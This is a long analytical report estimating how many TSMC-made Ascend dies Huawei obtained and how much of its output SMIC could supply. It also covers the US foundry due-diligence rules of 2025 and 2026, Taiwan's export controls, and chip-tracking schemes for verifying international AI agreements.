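In late October 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC had supplied only thousands of wafers, far fewer than SMIC. In March 2025, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. The next month, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the number at 2.9 million, in line with Heim's estimate of nearly three million. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues again wrote that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million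 dies. McGuire also gives nearly three million in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and dates their production to 2023 and 2024.

SemiAnalysis raised its estimate by a factor of at least 3.6 in under six months. Its first estimate was at most 10,000 wafers, which would hold about 800,000 dies at roughly 80 per wafer. The 2.9 million dies in its later estimates would need at least 36,000 wafers.

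None of these figures is a count. The officials who spoke to CSIS may have seen TSMC's numbers, since TSMC was cooperating with the Commerce Department, but CSIS doesn't explain where they got their figure and qualifies it with "if true". SemiAnalysis's figure appears to come from its own commercial industry model. The figures near three million may also share a source, because the people who work on this question talk to each other. For example, CSIS thanks Heim for comments on a draft.

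### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a batch of wafers can produce is:

Accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator × share that survives packaging

TSMC's yield for this die isn't public. A die the size of the 910B's would yield about 49% at the defect rate that gave Nvidia's 826 mm² dies a 41.5% yield in 2020. TSMC had three more years to improve the process, and Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty cores switched off, so the usable share was probably higher. The table uses 49% as a cautious figure and applies CSIS's packaging survival rate of 75%.

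| | 2 million dies | 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers needed if every die works | 25,000 | 36,000 |
| Wafers needed at a 49% yield | 51,000 | 74,000 |
| 910Cs before packaging losses | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| 910Cs after packaging losses | 750,000 | 1.09 million |

The last two rows assume that the estimates count only working dies. CSIS interprets its figure that way, but a foundry normally ships whole wafers, including the defective dies. If the officials multiplied the number of TSMC wafers by 80 dies per wafer, and only 49% of those dies worked, Huawei could have made about 370,000 910Cs from two million dies, or 540,000 from 2.9 million.

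Patel, Nishball and Xie calculate that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Their calculation uses every die, leaving no allowance for packaging losses. If a quarter of the 910C packages failed, the number of working 910Cs would fall from 1.05 million to about 790,000.

They also report that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. For 2.9 million working dies, this implies a price of about $13,800 per wafer if every die worked and $6,800 at a 49% yield. For two million, it implies $20,000 and $9,800 respectively. The actual price would help show which combination is closest, but TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices. Even for the newer 3 and 5 nm nodes, Epoch AI has to estimate wafer sales by dividing TSMC's published revenue by an estimated price.

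The $500 million figure may not be independent evidence. Patel, Nishball and Xie may have derived it from the possible $1 billion penalty, which implies the same value. They mention the penalty in the same passage, wrongly treating it as already imposed. Reuters' sources put the penalty at "$1 billion or more", which would make $500 million a minimum.

### How much SMIC had really made

Before the teardown, analysts could estimate SMIC's output of AI dies by working back from the number of Ascend chips on the market, but this only works if SMIC made all the dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each. At 16 good dies per wafer, the figure CSIS's source gave, SMIC would have needed at least 32,000 wafers to make all the dies for these chips, but none if TSMC had made them.

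The same comparison can cover both 2024 and 2025, the years in which Huawei drew on the stockpile. Patel and colleagues put 2025 shipments at 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together with the 2024 chips, these contain 2 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei used 2.6 to 3 million dies.

If TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, they would have covered all or nearly all of the 2.6 million to 3 million that Huawei needed. If it supplied two million, SMIC would have had to make the other 0.6 million to 1 million, or up to a third of the total. Estimates of SMIC's share therefore depend heavily on how many dies TSMC delivered, which is uncertain.

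McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. He notes that the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned to have made in China, has a lower total processing performance than the 910C. This is weak evidence, because Huawei had good reason to choose smaller dies for SMIC even if SMIC had already made some of the larger ones. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was making enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei lacked the memory to finish all the chips.

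Official and private estimates of China's output in 2025 were far apart:

| Source | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025, cited by McGuire | 200,000 AI chips made in China |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 Ascends |

Patel and colleagues call the figure of 200,000 significantly inaccurate. Part of the gap could come from different definitions, since their total includes chips with TSMC dies, while the Commerce Department may have meant only what Chinese foundries could supply. Epoch AI's agreement with SemiAnalysis adds little evidence, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from other analysts' estimates, according to its methodology for chip sales.

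McGuire also says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm's own figure was 805,000. He may have used an older estimate or confused 2025 with 2026, for which SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs made with Chinese memory.

#### Was the yield 20% or 40%?

SMIC's yield was also in dispute in early 2025. CSIS's source put it at about 20%, but on 24 February the Financial Times reported roughly 40%, citing two anonymous people. Industry sources told CSIS that the 40% figure was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked with reduced performance. In May, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho estimated about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

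SMIC's phone chips, whose yield CSIS puts at 50% to 70%, offer a rough check. If the yield of a 137 mm² phone chip is 70%, the same defect rate would leave about 18% of 665 mm² dies without a defect. If the phone-chip yield is 50%, only about 3% of the large dies would have no defect. For 40% of the large dies to be free of defects, about 83% of the phone chips would have to be. This supports CSIS's lower figure for flawless dies, though 40% could still be right for dies that Huawei can sell in some form.

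TSMC's dies could also have inflated estimates of SMIC's yield. Suppose SMIC got 480,000 good dies from 30,000 wafers, a yield of 20%. An analyst who knew the number of wafers but credited SMIC with another 480,000 dies from TSMC would have calculated 40%. Nothing suggests that the Financial Times' sources made this mistake, but anyone comparing finished Ascend chips with SMIC's wafers could have made it.

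At a 20% yield, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to make 2.9 million good dies. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production in early 2025 at 20,000 wafers a month, so the dies would have taken all of that capacity for nine months, leaving none for Huawei's phone chips or other customers. At a 40% yield, they would have taken four and a half months.

But SMIC was expanding quickly. CSIS's sources said it had obtained American equipment from other Chinese plants, which had bought the equipment by promising to make only less advanced chips. SMIC aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Ascend dies, a 20% yield would give 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to use all its wafers this way, but even a small part of this capacity could replace the TSMC supply.

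### The memory stockpile

Huawei's stock of high-bandwidth memory limits how many of its dies can become 910Cs.

The US government made this stock easier to build. Its plan to restrict sales of advanced HBM to all of China leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't announce the controls until 2 December and didn't require full compliance until 31 December. CSIS criticized the government for losing the element of surprise. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. They put the total at 13 million, including other suppliers and routes.

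Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory for 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging survival rate of 80%, these chips would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

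Smuggled memory could raise that figure. Patel, Nishball and Xie allege that some Samsung memory reached China after the controls in packages with a cheap processor die, using solder weak enough for the buyer to remove the memory easily. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in 2025 left enough memory in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, bringing the total for 2026 to 430,000. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two companies' revenue.

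### Production in 2026 and what is left

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They thought the TSMC dies would run out within nine months, but that memory would limit production more. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026.

Other forecasts were higher. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The sources said 600,000 was roughly double the 910C's 2025 output, which would mean Huawei made about 300,000 that year, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

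Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches Huawei's plans as reported by the Wall Street Journal. Huawei got around much of the memory shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
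| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only the 910C can use the TSMC dies, since the 950 models have a different design. The dies could therefore be in at most 29% of Huawei's 2026 units, but the 910Cs account for about 40% of its expected computing power that year. Epoch AI compares chips by dividing their peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A 910C performs up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.81 times as many as an H100 on paper. By this measure, the 910Cs provide about 350,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

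SMIC still lagged TSMC in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC's 7 nm lines yielded substantially fewer good dies per wafer. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the TSMC dies that Huawei still has. Epoch AI models the whole foreign stockpile as used up by the end of 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out there by late August. A dwindling stockpile could explain this, but so could strong demand or a memory shortage.

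### Drawing up a balance

A verifier who wanted to know whether a country had hidden AI chips could draw up a material balance, much as an accountant reconciles a warehouse's stock with its deliveries:

Unaccounted for = made at home + imported + diverted − declared − scrapped

The table shows an attempt at this for dies of the 910B design at the end of 2025, in millions. Huawei has not declared any dies to a verifier, so the table uses the dies in the accelerators it shipped in 2024 and 2025 in place of declared dies. The low column combines the figures that give the smallest remainder, and the high column combines those that give the largest.

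| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by SMIC in 2025 | 0.4 | 2.5 | Commerce Department's 200,000 chips, counted as 910Cs; Patel and colleagues |
| Diverted from TSMC | 2.0 | 2.9 | CSIS; Patel and colleagues |
| In shipped accelerators | −2.2 | −2.0 | Patel and colleagues |
| Scrapped in packaging | −0.7 | −0.7 | 75% survival |
| **Unaccounted for** | **−0.5** | **2.7** | |

The result ranges from a shortfall of half a million dies to a surplus of 2.7 million. A stock can't be negative, so the estimates that produce a shortfall can't all be right. SMIC must have made more dies, some of them perhaps in 2024, or Huawei must have shipped fewer chips. The range of 3.2 million dies is enough for about 1.2 million 910Cs after packaging losses, more than Huawei's estimated shipments of all Ascends in 2025. With an error this large, the balance couldn't show whether Huawei had hidden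 a million dies or none.

A verifier could also easily count the same dies twice by treating the 805,000 Ascends shipped in 2025 as China's domestic production and then adding the stockpile of diverted TSMC dies, because many of those dies were used in the shipped chips.

A balance for all AI chips would also need to include imports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Together they had about as much computing power as 224,000 H100s. Epoch AI derives Nvidia's unit sales from its revenue and assumes a 2024 price of $10,000 to $15,000 per H20, so the same revenue could mean 50% more chips at the low price than at the high one. H20 imports are still among the better-known terms in the balance because Nvidia publishes its revenue. Smuggled chips are harder to count because smugglers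 publish no such figures. CSIS cites a report by The Information that found at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million.

A verifier's worst error would have been to leave out the diverted dies. Before October 2024, a verifier would probably have counted none, since the rules forbade the trade and no one had reported it. Two to 2.9 million working dies are enough to make 910Cs equivalent to about 610,000 to 880,000 H100s. The upper figure equals Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026. More accurate data on SMIC's yield would not have revealed the missing dies, and could have made the verifier more confident in a wrong total.

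### Did the export controls fail?

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues called Huawei's access to TSMC "a huge failure in enforcement". The numbers support this, since Huawei got enough dies to cover most or all of its Ascend production for two years from TSMC, the supplier that the US government could control most directly. That gave SMIC time to expand. CSIS argues that controls with large loopholes and weak enforcement have the drawbacks of a strict policy without its strategic benefits. It notes that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police exports of all kinds.

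McGuire draws the opposite conclusion, writing of Huawei's position in late 2025 that the company "is evidence that the controls are working". Huawei's chips were falling further behind Nvidia's, and even if it made 800,000 of them in 2025, they would have only about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. His article argues against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But Epoch AI reached a similar figure for 2026, less than 4%.

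Huawei's orders from TSMC also support McGuire's view, since a company with a good domestic supplier would have had little reason to buy millions of dies through an intermediary. SMIC had no EUV machines and was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection, all of which export controls restricted. CSIS writes that before the 2020 ban, Huawei was poised to challenge Nvidia in China with chips made by TSMC.

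These positions are largely compatible because they concern different controls. The ban on making chips for Huawei failed while TSMC was filling the order, but the limits on chipmaking equipment held well enough to make TSMC's dies worth obtaining by deception. SemiAnalysis has argued both points. Less than a year after calling the TSMC orders a huge failure, it concluded that controls had succeeded in limiting Chinese production, mainly because of memory. It also reported that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

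The main disagreement is over how much the failure helped China. If SMIC could have made the dies itself a year later, Huawei mostly gained time, but if it couldn't, the TSMC dies gave China computing power it would otherwise have lacked. Huawei's output after the stockpile runs out should help settle this.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 imply about 590,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is about 50% higher, although SemiAnalysis had predicted that production would fall. But excluding the 910Cs and the chips with smuggled memory lowers the 2026 estimate to about 490,000, which is below the 2025 total. If Epoch AI is right that the stockpile will be gone by the end of 2026, Huawei's 2027 output will be the first measure of how much it can produce without TSMC's dies.

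## How the foundry rules were rebuilt in 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department's letter of November 2024 stopped TSMC from shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, but it bound only TSMC. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 applies to every foundry and packaging company under US export controls. BIS published it on 16 January and gave companies until 31 January to comply.

Under the earlier guidance, a foundry could rely on a customer's performance figures unless it noticed a red flag. Under the new BIS rule, a customer's statement is no longer enough by itself, and every advanced chip counts as a controlled AI chip until a source BIS trusts shows otherwise.

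### The rule as a procedure

BIS presumes that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in the stricter tier of the performance limits and was designed or marketed for data centres. Without the presumption about data centres, a customer could escape some of the controls by misdescribing the chip's purpose.

A foundry with a new order can work through the rule in four steps:

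1. Check the process. A planar chip from an older node falls outside the rule.
2. Check the designer. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorized" status, the presumption falls away and the designer's own performance figures count.
3. For any other designer, check who will package the chip. Either the foundry must do it, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list must.
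4. Have that company certify the number of transistors in the finished package. Below the limit, the presumption falls away. Otherwise, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and get a licence wherever such a chip needs one.

The transistor count is estimated by multiplying the transistor density of the process by the die area, the same quick method used in Red Flag 19, the 2023 warning sign. The certifying company adds up the counts for the dies in the package. The new rule doesn't require a second count from the layout in close cases, so the foundry doesn't need to open the design file.

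The limit depends on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM. The last column shows the largest total die area that stays within the higher limit, assuming a density of 91 million transistors per square millimetre, the quoted figure for TSMC's original 7 nm process.

| Shipped in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM | Largest area without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion | 330 mm² |
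| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion | 385 mm² |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion | 440 mm² |

BIS's explanation of the rule skips 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake.

#### Approved and authorized companies

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. Most were large American companies, such as Nvidia, Apple and Alphabet, but it also included MediaTek, Sony and Nokia. The list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including specialists such as Amkor and ASE and foundries that do their own packaging, such as TSMC and Samsung.

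A committee of officials from several departments decides who joins either list. It considers a company's record on export controls, its ownership, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country can't join. BIS thought they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to get advanced chips made.

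Authorized status is for designers that BIS hasn't yet vetted. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups that BIS considers low-risk, has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. These criteria alone were originally meant to be enough until 13 April 2026. After that, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied.

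The foundry reports to BIS on its authorized designers every quarter. Each report lists the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a questionnaire about the customer. The foundry has to check, for example, whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether anyone in the deal is on a US sanctions or export-control list, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any worrying answer that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

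BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few companies can make these chips, while many design and package them. It estimated that all the new requests and reports would total 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, an average of less than 14 minutes each. That seems too low, because the form requires a company to investigate its customer.

### A Sophgo-type order under the rule

Suppose that a Chinese designer had ordered the 910B's die from TSMC in February 2025 and had not been on the Entity List. The order would have failed as follows:

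| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm, so BIS presumes that the chip is controlled |
| Designer | Headquarters in Beijing, so neither approval nor authorized status is possible |
| Packaging by TSMC | About 61 billion transistors, twice the limit |
| Packaging by an approved company | Same count, same result |
| Packaging by any other company | Nobody can certify the count, so the presumption stands |

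Under the new rules, TSMC would have had to apply for a licence or refuse the order. It could have known this from the process, the customer's address and the die area, without learning anything about Huawei or trusting Sophgo's performance figures. Red Flag 19 was ambiguous for this die, but even the lower estimate of its transistor count, 44 billion, is well above the new limit of 30 billion.

A dishonest customer could still have ordered a smaller die. A 330 mm² die with the performance density of the fastest 910B, about 9.6, would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3,170. That is half the 910B's TPP but well above the 1,600 at which the stricter tier starts for a chip this dense. But the die's transistor count would be just low enough to overcome the presumption.

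Such a chip would still need a licence for China, because the performance limits continue to apply. But with the presumption gone, the foundry would again depend on the customer's figures to know that a licence was needed. The customer could have each die packaged separately and put twice as many packages on its circuit boards. It would lose some performance, since data moves more slowly between packages than within one, but a company in Huawei's position might have accepted that.

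BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. The 910B's figures suggest that BIS was too confident.

### What happens if a trusted designer lies

Approved designers face no transistor limit. The foundry can accept their performance figures, so the system still relies on these companies to report honestly. Quarterly reports don't cover them either, so BIS wouldn't see an unusually large order where it would otherwise be most likely to look.

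BIS accepted this risk because it had vetted the companies and could revoke their status. An approved designer has to report any material change to the information it gave, and the foundry has to keep checking its customers. Accepting the risk seems reasonable for the companies on the first list. If Apple ordered dies for Huawei, it would risk losing access to TSMC and, with it, most of its business. The risk will grow if BIS adds smaller companies that have less to lose.

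Authorized designers are a more realistic weak point. A front company in Taiwan could hide its Chinese owner and claim authorized status before the US government had examined it. The foundry's questionnaire might reveal the owner, but the same kind of check failed to link Sophgo's order to Huawei.

The quarterly reports would at least show BIS how many chips the company was buying, but they would arrive late. A foundry doesn't have to report a sale made at the start of February until the end of May. If TSMC's deliveries for the Sophgo order were spread evenly from January 2023 to October 2024, four months' worth would have been 360,000 to 530,000 dies. A report could therefore have come too late to stop those dies but in time to stop most of the rest.

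Foundry rules can't stop a later buyer from smuggling a chip that the designer described honestly. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule mostly doesn't apply to finished computers and the cards inside them.

### Was the rule in force?

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide licences for AI chips. BIS had issued that rule in the same week as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The foundry rule determined which chips counted as controlled, but it applied worldwide through the licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule also amended a licence exception that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

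The announcement did not repeal either rule. Chips for China still needed a licence under the limits of 2022 and 2023, so the presumption still mattered there. A foundry's obligations were much less clear when it sent a presumed AI chip to a country that only the AI Diffusion Rule covered. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty from May 2025 onwards about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid.

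BIS itself continued to treat the foundry rule as law. On 7 April 2026, six days before the designers' deadline, it moved the date to 31 December. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says that companies needed more time to apply and that BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

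The extension also let designers hold authorized status for longer without applying for approval. A company that applies on the last day of 2026 could keep the status until late June 2027.

Two months after the extension, the department reportedly shelved guidance on the foundry controls. Members of Congress from both parties, including Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sent letters about the controls. Moolenaar implied in his letter, which Reuters reported in August, that the loophole Huawei and Sophgo had used still needed closing.

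That description was too strong if it meant the exact order Sophgo had placed, because the existing rule would have stopped a die of that size. It was fair if Moolenaar meant that Chinese designers could still get advanced chips without a licence, since they could do so for chips below the transistor limit. Foundries seem to have taken the rule seriously. Some Chinese companies had independent packaging and test companies confirm that their chips were not controlled, and then received them without a licence, according to the South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. They probably would not have done this if foundries had been ignoring the presumption.

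### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed a new interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Most of the attention went to Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centres, which is a separate problem from foundries. BIS didn't mention foundries in its press release (BIS 2026). It credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS issued the rule.

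Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), designers in certain countries can no longer overcome the presumption with a transistor count, whether the foundry or an approved packaging company certifies it. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the change applies to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or another country in US Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national-security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. It also applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

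| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | No transistor limit | No change |
| Authorized | No transistor limit, quarterly reports | No change |
| In China or with a Chinese parent | No licence if the certified count was below the limit and the chip met the performance limits | Licence for every chip the presumption covers |
| In one of the five added countries, not approved | Same as above | Presumption stands |
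| In a country outside these groups, not approved or authorized | Same as above | No change |

This closes the loophole that a half-size Ascend die would have offered. In one account of the same scheme, a Chinese-funded company sets up a front in Southeast Asia, splits an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

It also covers a company like PowerAIR, the Singaporean customer that TSMC dropped after the Huawei discovery. Under the 2025 rule, a company registered in Singapore could have relied on a transistor count unless BIS had put it on the Entity List. Now it would need BIS's approval first, even if nobody had found a Chinese owner.

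The five countries were chosen for their risk of diversion. Exports of AI chips to them now need a licence too, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet certain reporting conditions. But intermediaries can move, and a front company in a country outside the listed groups could still use a transistor count, at least until BIS reacts. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries after consulting other officials, and it requires foundries to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership of their customers.

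The new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS now says it never enforced. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), treats the repeal as formalising the decision of May 2025. The new rule also amended the foundry presumption, so the presumption must still have been in force.

On the day BIS filed the rule, Moolenaar called it an important step against loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His statement covered the rule's limits on remote access and didn't mention the foundry changes.

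### TSMC and Samsung stop shipments

TSMC told Chinese customers that it would halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until the US government licensed them, according to a Reuters report that 박 relays. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had given some Chinese customers a similar notice. The newspaper named Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok's parent company ByteDance as Samsung customers. Neither foundry stopped every shipment to China, and the reports don't establish how many chips were affected.

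Reuters also quoted a source who said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until then. This fits the 2025 rule, which came after the November 2024 letter and allowed chips below the transistor limit. It also fits TechInsights' finding that TSMC had made Enflame's S60 AI chip on N6, a later version of its 7 nm process. The source's statement doesn't show that these designers broke any rules or passed chips to Huawei.

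*TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it checked its compliance. Nikkei doesn't explain why, but the new rule gave TSMC reason to check both where its customers were located and who owned them.

### Objections from industry

The main complaint is that the rule covers ordinary chips. Morales points out that it applies to processes about ten years old and to chips for phones, televisions and cars. This results directly from closing the transistor-count routes. TSMC's 16 nm process fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even the largest die a lithography machine can print, at 858 mm², would have an approximated transistor count of only about 25 billion. Any single 16 nm die could therefore pass under the 2025 rule if an acceptable company packaged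 it, but a Chinese designer now needs a licence for the same die.

An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license phone chips but that the delays could disrupt production considerably, according to 박. The concern is plausible because BIS estimated in January 2025 that the original rule would add 375 licence applications a year, even though most small chips then had a way around the presumption.

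BIS could have lowered the transistor limit instead, but a single limit can't separate AI chips from phone chips well. At the 910B's performance density, a 7 nm die needs only about 167 mm², or about 15 billion transistors by BIS's formula, to reach a TPP of 1,600 and enter the stricter tier. A 7 nm phone chip the size of the one in the Mate 60 Pro comes to about 10 billion, so a limit between the two might work for that process. But Apple's A17 Pro, a 3 nm phone chip from 2023, has 19 billion. BIS would need different limits for different processes and have to keep revising them.

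The case for exempting the oldest processes is stronger. An AI chip made at 16 nm would be slow and use a lot of power compared with one made at 7 nm, and SMIC can already make chips at 14 nm. Requiring licences for 16 nm television chips therefore probably does little to limit Chinese computing power. The best argument for including the oldest processes is simplicity, since BIS doesn't have to decide which combinations of old dies might still be useful.

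South Korean companies worry instead that they could lose orders from China and Southeast Asia. 이 reports that Samsung and five other Korean companies are on the approved packaging list, and that smaller designers without BIS approval were the main users of the transistor-count routes. Korean designers can still use these routes, so the damage depends on how much of the business from these routes came from the countries that BIS excluded.

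Companies also had almost no time to prepare. Morrison Foerster writes that industry had generally expected some of the changes, but that others were unexpected and will have major effects. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. US law exempts export-control rules from the usual requirement to consult first.

The rush of Samsung memory into China before the HBM deadline of December 2024 shows why BIS might prefer short notice. The three days between filing and enforcement in November 2026 left far less time to stockpile, and the grace period covered only goods already in transit that met certain conditions.

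### Taiwan's own controls

US rules apply to TSMC because it uses American technology, but its headquarters, most of its factories and many of its records are in Taiwan. Taiwan's government therefore has powers that the Commerce Department lacks, such as searching premises and prosecuting people there.

In June 2025, Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers of strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to export such goods to either company. Like the US Entity List, the list works only if the exporter knows who the real buyer is, so on its own it would not have exposed the Sophgo order.

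In October 2026, Taiwan was planning to add criminal penalties, which could change the incentives of the people who arrange such orders. A fine falls on the company, and an intermediary with few assets, such as a newly registered consultancy, can close rather than pay. Prison is a more serious threat to its managers, but only if they are within reach of Taiwanese courts, and managers of a company in Beijing mostly are not.

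## What teardowns could do for a verifier of AI agreements

An international agreement to limit AI would need a verifier, a body that checks whether states and companies comply. Most proposals for such agreements restrict how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, so the verifier has to know where the world's AI chips are. Watching every declared data centre achieves little if a state also has an undeclared one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such facilities "dark compute" and treats finding them as a critical challenge.

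The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips, equal in computing power to about 610,000 to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, show how large a gap in this knowledge can be.

### How the proposals would trace chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early scheme that later proposals draw on. Monitors at the foundries would count the wafers and record every handover as they were made into dies and then finished chips. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. A directory would list each finished chip's unique number and its owner, and inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips.

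This looked feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. Shavit noted that the companies that cut up and package the wafers are less concentrated, so dies need secure transport at that stage. Public information about where the Ascend dies went also ends at this stage.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Chips that have been lost track of are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. In the version they consider feasible now, owners declare their chips, inspectors check a random sample on site, and cameras are used to detect chips leaving.

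In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. One of their methods for finding undeclared clusters is a chain of custody, in which the verifier would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers.

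Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip plants and two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production tracking to work because so few companies can make advanced chips, but they think existing hidden capacity is a harder problem. Satellites can reliably find sites with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more, but if a state actively conceals its sites, the verifier can't rule out hidden ones with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

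Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate an upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. But this limit depends on the total being right, and a total that left out the TSMC dies would have missed six to nine times the computing power of a 100,000-H100 site.

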